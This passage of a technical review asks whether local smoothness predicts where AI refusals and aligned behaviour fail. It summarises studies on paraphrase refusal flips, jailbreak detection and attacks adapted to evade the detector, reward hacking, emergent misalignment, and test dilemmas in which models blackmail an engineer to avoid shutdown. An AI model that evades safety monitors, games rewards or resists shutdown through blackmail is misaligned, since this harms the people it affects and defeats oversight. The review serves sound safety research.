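The values at 0.75 are close to the reported ones. At 0.70, the two rates would differ about fourfold, and at 0.65 they would be fairly similar. The models' scores differ, since a randomly chosen refusal by Mistral would have the higher score about 91% of the time. But the ratio between the confusion rates is a poor measure of the size of that difference.

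More fundamentally, a high score doesn't show that the model contradicted itself. The five accepted prompts come from the whole collection, not just from variants of the same request, and the retrieval step doesn't require a minimum similarity. The score also rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike. If a model refuses every version of a request, the nearest accepted prompts will be about something else, and the refusals could get a high score even though they are consistent.

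The scores are high enough to suggest that many pairs differed substantially. Probability shift and perplexity contrast together contribute at most 0.6 to a score. Mistral's average of 0.737 therefore requires an average token drift of at least 0.34, which seems high for prompts that share most of their words.

Some variants of a prompt may not be true paraphrases. Two requests on the same topic can reach a cosine similarity of 0.60 while asking for different things, and strengthening an alarming keyword can change what a request means. In the breakdown for Mistral 7B, the confusion rate was highest (64%) for variants that shared many characters with the original but were among the least similar in meaning.

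Anonto and colleagues use the same breakdown to argue that refusals are most inconsistent for safe paraphrases. Low-risk prompts that closely resembled the original in meaning and wording had a confusion rate of 59% (19 of 32 refusals), against 28% (5 of 18) for high-risk prompts with a similar meaning but less shared wording. These counts are small, and low-risk prompts with less shared wording had a rate of 27% (3 of 11), so the difference may have more to do with shared wording than with risk.

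A simpler measure would be neighborhood agreement within each group of paraphrases, which needs no token scores or cutoff.

### The same rewording can affect models differently

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) provides a small but cleaner comparison. It placed a statement before each request linking the request to the work of a lawyer or a supreme court, then paraphrased that statement while keeping the request fixed. With Llama, the number of refusals out of 200 changed by only one for either statement. With Apertus, refusals rose from 34 to 57 for the lawyer statement and from 29 to 55 for the court statement.

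These totals could understate the instability. If rewording turned ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, the total would not change.

The effect of wording on refusals also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals under prompts that varied in how strongly they insisted on an answer. It reports that, on a task about judging offensive language, several models refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer, with refusal rates reaching 74% for Llama 2 13B and 40% for Gemma 2 9B. On natural language inference, the phrasing made little or no difference. Insisting on an answer changes the instruction as well as the wording, so this isn't purely a test of paraphrases.

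### Refusals of harmful requests

The opposite failure is when a model refuses a harmful request but complies after someone rewords it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested this on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Heverin took about 65 requests that each model had refused and made 25 variants of each. He classified every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and counted either kind of compliance as a flip.

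| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Requests with at least one flip | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Flips when asked for the text of a ransom note | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Flips when asked for code that records keystrokes | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Flips when asked for other or mixed outputs | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Flips when asked for other malware code | 0% | 0% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of requests. With GPT-4o, only 28% of requests flipped at least once in 25 attempts, and those requests averaged about four flips each. If every variant had had the same 4.4% chance of a flip, about 67% of requests would have flipped at least once. A smoothness map could record this kind of variation between inputs.

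Heverin also measured the mix of outcomes around each request by its entropy:

H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. If a model refuses all 25 variants, H is 0. If it refuses 20 and fully complies with 5, H is 0.72. The median was 0 for both models, so at least half of the requests were completely stable. The study also gives one value per model for all responses combined, 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4.1, but this depends only on the overall rates of the three response types. It would be the same whether the flips were spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few.

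The type of output seemed to matter more than the style of rewording, which had only a small effect. But some types may contain very few original requests. The rates for ransom notes equal 4 and 6 flips out of 25, so they could come from the variants of just one request. Heverin reports that the pattern held after a statistical correction for variants that came from the same request, but such corrections are unreliable if a type has only a few original requests.

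Some flips may not be failures, because a model might reasonably answer the variants that asked for a high-level or conceptual description instead of the original output. Heverin also collected only one response per variant, so any randomness in the models' answers, rather than the wording, could have caused some flips.

### Using steepness to detect jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In 2024, Gradient Cuff used local steepness to detect them. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from what they call the refusal loss, which is the probability that the model does *not* refuse:

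φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

They estimate it by generating N responses to the same prompt and taking the share that contain no refusal phrase. Call this estimate f(x). Counting phrases is not a differentiable operation, so backpropagation can't supply the gradient. Instead, they add a small random vector to the embedding of every token, generate N more responses, and see how much f changes. With P random directions u₁ to u_P and a step size μ, the estimated gradient is

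g(x) = Σᵢ [ ( f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ) / μ ] · uᵢ

The detector first rejects any prompt for which f(x) is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more often than not. It then rejects any remaining prompt for which ‖g(x)‖ is above a threshold, chosen so that the detector rejects no more than a set share of ordinary queries, usually 5%. With N = P = 10, the detector needs up to 110 responses per prompt.

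Steepness helps because successful jailbreaks tend to be fragile. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) shows the average refusal loss for Vicuna 7B around 100 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreaks. Around ordinary prompts, the loss is flat and close to 1, so the model answers even when noise alters the embeddings. Around jailbreaks, the loss peaks at the unaltered prompt and falls quickly as the noise increases. Attackers search for wording that gets past the refusal, but the model still refuses many nearby inputs.

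Hu and colleagues tested the detector on six types of jailbreak:

| Model | Jailbreaks rejected, step 1 only | Jailbreaks rejected, both steps | Ordinary queries rejected, step 1 only | Ordinary queries rejected, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The gradient step helped most on Vicuna, the model that refused fewer jailbreaks on its own. The detector was less reliable against attackers who knew about it. Adapting one attack to the detector lowered the rejection rate on Vicuna from 69% to 36%, although most other adapted attacks gained little.

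The estimated gradient also reflects chance. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time and adding noise to the embeddings makes no difference, so the true gradient is zero. The share of refusals will still typically differ by about 0.18 between two sets of ten responses. Dividing this by the step size of 0.02 gives an apparent gradient of about 9. A prompt that the model never refuses, with or without the noise, has an estimated gradient of exactly zero. The second step may therefore detect jailbreaks partly because the model refuses them only some of the time, not only because the refusal loss is steep nearby.

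Gradient Cuff still worked on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, when Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested it against nine types of attack in *SoK*. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 23.7% to 14.8%, close to the 13.5% of the best method they tested. It was much worse at detecting attacks spread over several turns of conversation, missing 65% in one set of these and 71% in the other.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that Hu and colleagues' defense added about 40 seconds per query, while the unprotected model responded in less than a second. The defense also rejected many harmless prompts in several tests. One test used prompts that only look harmful, whereas Hu and colleagues had used ordinary chat queries. A harmless prompt can be close to the refusal boundary, so a steep refusal loss does not prove bad intent.

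The two assessments differ sharply on one multi-turn attack. Wang and colleagues found that it got past Gradient Cuff 65% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.3% on the same model. A difference in the detection threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, because their results were similar for most of the other attacks they both tested.

### Disturbances inside the model

Researchers can also test a refusal by disturbing the activations inside a model while the prompt stays the same. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, measured how much small disturbances affected the model's original response y to a prompt x. They used the negative log-likelihood:

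L(x, y) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

π is the probability the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If a refusal has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, L is 2.1. If a disturbance lowers each probability to 0.7, L rises to 7.1, and the probability of that exact refusal falls from 12% to 0.08%. A large rise in L after a small disturbance indicates that the refusal is sensitive.

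The measure can rise even when the model still refuses, because it may refuse in different words. Gu and colleagues therefore also used a second language model to judge whether the responses after a disturbance were unsafe. Small disturbances produced unsafe responses even from models that almost always refused the same requests without them.

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues trained models to keep their original responses under similar disturbances. They then blended each trained model with its original version to limit any loss of general ability. The table shows the share of test cases with unsafe responses, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and the adjacent layers.

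| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 29% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35% | 28% |

Accuracy on common-sense questions fell by at most 5 percentage points. The improvement varied greatly between models, and in all three a different layer became the most vulnerable. The test also used the same kind of disturbance as the training, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds. It also doesn't show how the models would respond to reworded requests, since most points in activation space may not correspond to any text, including those near the borders of the stable regions described earlier.

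### When a sharp change is correct

A model that refuses every request will keep refusing when the wording changes. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and one version of the training produced a model that came close to this. It raised the refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%, but it also raised the refusal rate from 2% to 74% on a separate set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous.

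The intended boundary between refusing and answering was inside the topic of politics. For example, the model should refuse to write targeted propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about the same election. If H is the set of requests to refuse, the ideal refusal probability is 1 inside H and 0 outside it, with a jump at the boundary. A correct model's refusal probability therefore has to change steeply where a harmful request and a harmless one are close together.

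López-Ávila and colleagues generated 1,539 pairs of political requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic but differed in intent, so a model should refuse one and answer the other. The researchers compared a model trained only on refusals with one also trained on about 5,000 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
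|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| Refusals and harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% |

The harmless counterparts prevented 443 false refusals, but the model also failed to refuse 64 more harmful requests. These totals imply that the model handled both sides correctly in between 59% and 67% of pairs with refusals only, and in between 84% and 88% with the counterparts. With the counterparts, the model's decision therefore changed more sharply between the two sides, usually in the right direction.

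A useful test of refusals has to measure agreement among paraphrases separately from the difference between responses to harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. If one agreement score mixes the two, a model that gets better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones will look less stable. No smoothness score can separate the two cases without information about what the requests mean.

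The evidence from these pairs covers only one topic and mainly one model. López-Ávila and colleagues also used the same automated judge to select refusals for training and to score the results. They note that the line between persuasion and legitimate political information is a policy choice, so another developer could reasonably place the sharp change elsewhere.

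## Can local smoothness show where aligned behavior will fail to generalize?

The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. In one study of reward models, the judgments that a small change to the model could reverse were less likely to match a stronger model's judgments. But most of the practical benefit came from the size of the margin, and smoothness added little. Training can also teach a language model a bad policy that it follows consistently, and such a policy can look smooth.

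### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Call an input rough if the model's behavior changes a lot under small changes to it. The hypothesis is that, among new inputs with the same topic and the same model confidence, the rough ones fail more often:

P(failure | rough, confidence, topic) > P(failure | smooth, confidence, topic)

If the two rates are equal, the hypothesis is false. The comparison has to hold topic fixed as well as confidence, for a similar reason. Suppose a test has 1,000 chemistry prompts, of which the model gets 20% wrong, and 1,000 cooking prompts, of which it gets 2% wrong. If 80% of the chemistry prompts and 20% of the cooking prompts are rough, and rough and smooth prompts fail equally often within each topic, then rough prompts still fail 16.4% of the time overall and smooth ones 5.6%, only because more of the rough prompts are about chemistry.

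A simple way to measure a model's confidence in its aligned behavior is to give it the same prompt many times. If it refuses 55% of the time, that is enough to show that the prompt is a doubtful case, without testing reworded versions.

A fair test also needs prompts from a different source than the alignment training data. Researchers would have to choose the neighborhood and define failure before testing, because if they try enough combinations, one will probably show a relationship between smoothness and failure by chance.

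### Four kinds of input

An input can be rough or smooth, and the model's behavior there can be right or wrong.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rough** | The model refuses some wordings of a harmful request and answers others | The model says how much of a painkiller is safe, but not how much is lethal |
| **Smooth** | The model answers a harmful request however the user words it | The model refuses a harmful request however the user words it |

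The painkiller example has a real threshold, like the paired political requests in the previous section, and a smoothness score alone isn't enough to distinguish that threshold from an error.

Paraphrases remove this problem because they all call for the same behavior, so if a model's responses to them disagree, some must be wrong. But neighborhood agreement doesn't show how many. Suppose a model should refuse all 20 paraphrases of a request. Agreement is 70% whether it refuses 14 and gets 6 wrong, or refuses 6 and gets 14 wrong. If all 20 responses agree, they are either all right or all wrong, and agreement is 100% in both cases.

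A roughness measurement is therefore most useful if consistently wrong behavior is rare. How rare it is depends on the model and its training.

### A test on reward models

The closest direct test concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a common version that compares each score r_j with the average of the group of K responses:

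A_j = r_j − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

Training reinforces the response if this difference, called the advantage, is positive and suppresses it if the difference is negative, so a wrong sign pushes the language model in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues argue that wrong signs often cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses' true quality stalls or falls.

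They asked how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The model turns each prompt and response into a vector h_j, and its final layer computes the score w · h_j + b. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let h̄ be the average of the group's vectors. The constant b cancels, so A_j = w · (h_j − h̄).
2. Changing the weights w by δ changes the advantage by δ · (h_j − h̄).
3. This change is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖, and it reaches that size when δ points along h_j − h̄ or directly against it.
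4. The sign therefore cannot flip until ‖δ‖ reaches

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Like the certified radii for images, Δ_j is a margin divided by a slope, but the slope is with respect to the model's weights. The prompt and response stay fixed, so Δ_j does not measure smoothness across inputs.

Substituting the first step into the result gives Δ_j = ‖w‖ · |cos θ_j|, where θ_j is the angle between w and h_j − h̄. The radius is small when most of a response's difference from its group's average has no effect on its score. Suppose w has length 1. A response that differs from the average by 0.5 along w and 0.1 at right angles to w has an advantage of 0.5 and a radius of 0.98. A response that differs by 1 along w and 5 at right angles has twice the advantage but a radius of only 0.20.

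The radius is exact if only the final layer can change. For changes to the whole reward model, Ono and colleagues prove that the first-order radius is never larger than this one, and it may be much smaller. Δ_j therefore does not guarantee that the sign stays the same when other parts of the model change.

### Do small radii identify wrong signs?

Ono and colleagues used a small language model, Pythia 1B, to write eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They sorted the summaries into ten groups by radius and compared the signs from a reward model of the same size with those from a stronger one with 8 billion parameters. The signs agreed more often for summaries with larger radii. The study plots this relationship but reports no correlation.

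They also added noise to the smaller reward model, either to all its weights or to the embeddings of the input text, and recorded how often each sign stayed the same. The rank correlation between the radius and this frequency was 0.72 for weight noise and 0.67 for embedding noise.

The embedding test comes closest to measuring smoothness across inputs. It relates the radius to stability, and a separate comparison relates the radius to agreement with the stronger model. Even together, these results don't show that signs that are stable under input noise are more often right, because two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.67 with a third can be uncorrelated with each other.

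The summaries also came from the same language model that had supplied the reward model's training examples, so the ten-group comparison is little evidence about out-of-distribution responses. Because the stronger model had labeled those examples, agreement with it shows how well the smaller model reproduces its labels, which isn't quite the same as correctly predicting what people prefer.

### Using the radius in training

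Ono and colleagues then changed the training procedure, replacing each advantage with

(1 − ε/Δ_j) · A_j

A response with a radius far above ε keeps nearly its full weight, while one with a radius below ε has its sign reversed. The threshold ε was set separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, between 10% and 50%, had a radius below it.

The table shows how often the stronger model chose the trained model's response over a reference response. GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge for the models with 2.8 and 3 billion parameters.

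| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Weighted by radius | Best of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
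| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

The gain was largest for Pythia 1B, where ordinary training had collapsed. Ordinary training reached 55.8% before it collapsed, against a peak of 62.1% for training weighted by radius. Stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have achieved most of the gain, but in practice developers have no stronger model they could use to decide when to stop.

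The results also depended heavily on the share of responses below ε. For Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20% when that share was 10%, and 60% when it was 40%. Ono and colleagues chose the best setting for each method using the same evaluation they report, which tends to inflate the results of methods with more settings to try.

More reliable signs did not always produce a better model. Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on about 2.3 million comparisons, which seemed to overfit it. Ordinary training then reached a win rate of 64% in a single run. Weighting by radius, with a share of 40%, raised the reward model's average agreement with the stronger reward model from 60% to 69%, but the win rate fell to 43%.

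### Would the advantage alone do as well?

The size of the advantage, |A_j|, is the reward model's margin, so it plays the role that confidence plays for a classifier. The other part of the radius, ‖h_j − h̄‖, is the slope. To separate the two, Ono and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with weights based on |A_j| alone:

| Weighting | Win rate (average ± standard deviation, three runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% ± 5.4 |
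| By advantage alone | 54.3% ± 2.5 |
| By the full radius | 60.0% ± 2.0 |

The advantage alone produced about 85% of the improvement. Including the slope added 5.7 percentage points. This gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but there were only three runs. The slope also differed much less than the advantage did between high-weight and low-weight responses.

This comparison concerns the final win rate, so it does not test the hypothesis, which is about whether the radius predicts wrong signs better than the advantage does. Sorting the 500 prompts' responses by |A_j| and comparing the two curves would answer that question for this model.

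The radius also can't identify a reward model's confident errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that language models still exploit a misleading feature when several separately trained reward models all reward it. If a reward model's final layer strongly rewards length, a long but poor response can have a high advantage and a large radius.

### Good behavior on the test, bad behavior elsewhere

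Language models can behave consistently well on one kind of prompt and still misbehave on another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Their test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of additional training data:

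| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

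Training on similar dilemmas almost eliminated the behavior on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of the broader audit, although its training data looked much less like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate on the test was 19%.

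Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone on the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues did not measure smoothness, so we can only infer how well it would have predicted their results. If a model misbehaves about 1% of the time on every wording of the test dilemmas, its neighborhood agreement is about 99%. The model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas and the one trained on advice could both score this high. They still differed on the audits, and measuring smoothness on the test prompts would then not have revealed that difference.

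A map of the audit prompts might have done better, but only if small changes to those prompts affected whether the model failed. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on the expectations about AI characters it learned from its original training text. If so, the model could play an unethical character consistently across many wordings.

However, in one of their experiments, misaligned behavior was considerably more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Changing the name is a small edit that shouldn't affect the ethics of the situation, so a test of neighborhood agreement could have exposed this weakness if it varied the name, but not if it varied only the phrasing.

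### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can change a model's behavior on inputs far from those examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes outside the subject it covers, and that does not come from a loss of ability. In the original case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, including telling users to electrocute themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, did not have this effect.

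Emergent misalignment shows that checking behavior near the training data is not enough. The error bound from the section on accuracy allows larger errors farther from the data, but it doesn't identify the distant prompts on which the model will fail. Measuring smoothness at distant prompts might help, though the studies described here did not try it. However, a model can be smooth around a prompt and still unsafe, as when a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer to a question 20% of the time regardless of how the user words it.

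There is some reason to expect stable misbehavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment to be a more stable result of training, and easier to reach, than misalignment confined to one subject. That finding is about what training produces and doesn't directly show how a model responds to rewording. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend strongly on the required response format, so some of these failures may be rough rather than stable.

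The failures vary across prompts, and a competing method already predicts part of this variation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice and had a language model rate the harmlessness of its answers from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 68 on everyday questions, 48 on a set of 24 questions from the original research, and 22 on questions from a harmfulness benchmark.

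They then tried to predict each question's score after fine-tuning from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They projected each prompt's activation onto 150 random directions, squared the results and fitted a linear model to the scores. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20–50% of the variation. The activations probably reflect topic to a large extent, so a smoothness measurement would have to improve on this kind of prediction.

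Some evidence on emergent misalignment is fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to restore the model's behavior and protect it against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on claims about recovery from it than on its existence.

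Rao and colleagues also found no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, even though the model answered harmless questions badly. The low scores on Zhang and colleagues' harmfulness benchmark suggest otherwise, but the two studies used different questions and models. If Rao and colleagues' result holds for a given model, a smoothness map of its refusals could look normal even after its answers to ordinary questions had become dangerous.

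Domingues and colleagues report that other models pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue. A map would probably miss these failures too. If one paraphrase in 100,000 contains the cue, a test of 20 paraphrases of each of 1,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including it.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show these behaviors in very different proportions, so a roughness measurement that predicted one behavior might not predict the others.

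### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers can also learn about rare failures from how much a model's behavior varies across prompts, without altering any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a particular bad behavior. A prompt with a probability of one in a thousand can still produce only good responses in an ordinary test.

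Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous prompts, −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extend it. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, if the values for one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000 are 0.01% and 0.1%, the factor is 0.75 and the forecast is:

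| One prompt in | Has a probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

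They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above 0.5, which is where a developer would most need a forecast.

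This method estimates how bad the worst prompt will be but doesn't identify it. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't show whether aligned behavior will generalize to prompts from a new source. But elicitation probabilities are a good benchmark for the hypothesis that local roughness predicts where aligned behavior will fail. If two prompts have the same probability of failure, a useful roughness measurement should show which one is more likely to fail after a change of wording or setting.

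A model can also be risky without any especially bad prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance of at least one such response is 63%. The probability is the same for every prompt, so a search for regions where it changes sharply would find none.

### When is a warning worth having?

Even a fairly good warning flags mostly prompts that the model handles correctly, because failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 10,000 prompts, and the roughest 10% of the prompts contain 40% of the failures:

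| | Failures | Correct responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as rough | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,940 | 0.67% |

The share of flagged prompts that fail is 4%, which is the overall failure rate (0.01) times the share of failures flagged (0.4), divided by the share of prompts flagged (0.1). Flagged prompts fail six times as often as unflagged ones, but 96% of flagged prompts are false alarms and 60% of failures go unflagged.

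Automatically blocking flagged responses would stop 960 good ones to prevent 40 failures, so the flag would be more useful for choosing what people should check. Reviewers would find one failure in every 25 flagged prompts, compared with one in every 100 chosen at random. The flag is worth using if finding a failure is worth more than the effort of 25 checks plus the computation needed to measure smoothness. If only 0.01% of prompts fail and the flag works equally well, reviewers need 2,500 checks to find each failure.

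Measuring smoothness may take a lot of computing. Testing ten paraphrases of each of 10,000 prompts requires 100,000 additional responses. If an automated judge can reliably recognize failures, developers could run it on the original 10,000 responses instead. Using roughness as a flag makes more sense when an expert must check each response, or when the consequences of a response become clear only later.

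To be useful, the flag also has to improve on simpler ones. Suppose the 1,000 prompts on which the model is least confident also contain 40 failures. If they are the same 40, smoothness adds nothing. If only 20 are the same, checking both lists finds 60 failures, but it takes more checks, and checking the 2,000 least confident prompts might find just as many.

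## Does making a model smoother repair its behavior where it was uneven?

Making an image classifier smoother generally makes it harder to fool, but the weakest classes gain the least unless the training treats them specially. In language models, correcting the average effect of typing errors and formatting changes often restores lost accuracy, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered prompts. None of the experiments described here smoothed only a model's rough regions and then counted the failures there.

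Such an experiment would be a stronger test than a correlation. Suppose a model fails on 12% of rough prompts and 4% of smooth ones. If roughness causes the extra failures, smoothing the rough regions should bring the 12% down towards 4%. If the rough prompts are just harder, the rate could stay near 12% however smooth the model becomes. But training that smooths a model also changes its accuracy and confidence, so the experiment would need to control for those changes.

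### Can a classifier be both smooth and accurate?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and some researchers had concluded that this was inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that it was not. They measured how close training images of different classes come to each other in the infinity-norm, leaving out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images:

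| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. For each class i, it computes f_i(x), the distance from x to the nearest member of that class divided by r, and it picks the class with the lowest value. Moving x by a distance t changes each f_i by at most t/r. For an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A move shorter than r leaves f_y below 1 and the others above 1, so the decision stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

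The proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a learner has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always reach 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet on these problems every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack, barely better than guessing. So although the separation of image classes shows that the data do not force a trade-off, it may still be impossible to learn the ideal classifier from a realistic number of images.

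### How smooth does training make a classifier?

Yang and colleagues also estimated a local Lipschitz constant at each test image. They searched within the attack size for the altered image with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios across the test images. This method estimates the anchored version of the constant, and the search can only underestimate it. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10.

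| Training | Average local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0% |
| Penalty on curvature (LLR) | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Penalty on gradients | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

TRADES penalizes differences between the outputs for an image and for an altered copy. It produced the smoothest and most robust classifier, but a low constant alone did not make a classifier robust. The gradient penalty and adversarial training reached almost the same average constant, yet adversarial training gave twice the accuracy under attack. The attention penalty described earlier also lowered Jacobian norms but left the networks easy to fool.

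The robustness did not carry over well to new images. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap. With the strongest TRADES setting, it raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3% and lowered the average constant to 8.1. Yang and colleagues recommend adding dropout, but with adversarial training it raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 and slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

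### Why some classes gain less

An average constant can fall while some classes remain fragile. *To be Robust or to be Fair* compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class:

| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
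| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

With adversarial training, the gap in error between cats and cars on unaltered images grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, although the error roughly tripled for both. Under attack, the classifier with ordinary training got every image wrong in all four classes, so their error rates were equal. Adversarial training then reduced the error much more for some classes than for others.

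In the study's theoretical explanation, robust training favors compact classes over spread-out ones. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, centered at −2 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The boundary with the lowest total error is at −0.34, and the error rates are 4.8% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out one. Now suppose an attacker can move any input by 1. The best boundary is then at 0.24, where it would be if the classes were centered at −1 and 1. On unaltered inputs, this boundary lowers the error rate to 1.3% for the compact class and raises it to 18.9% for the spread-out one.

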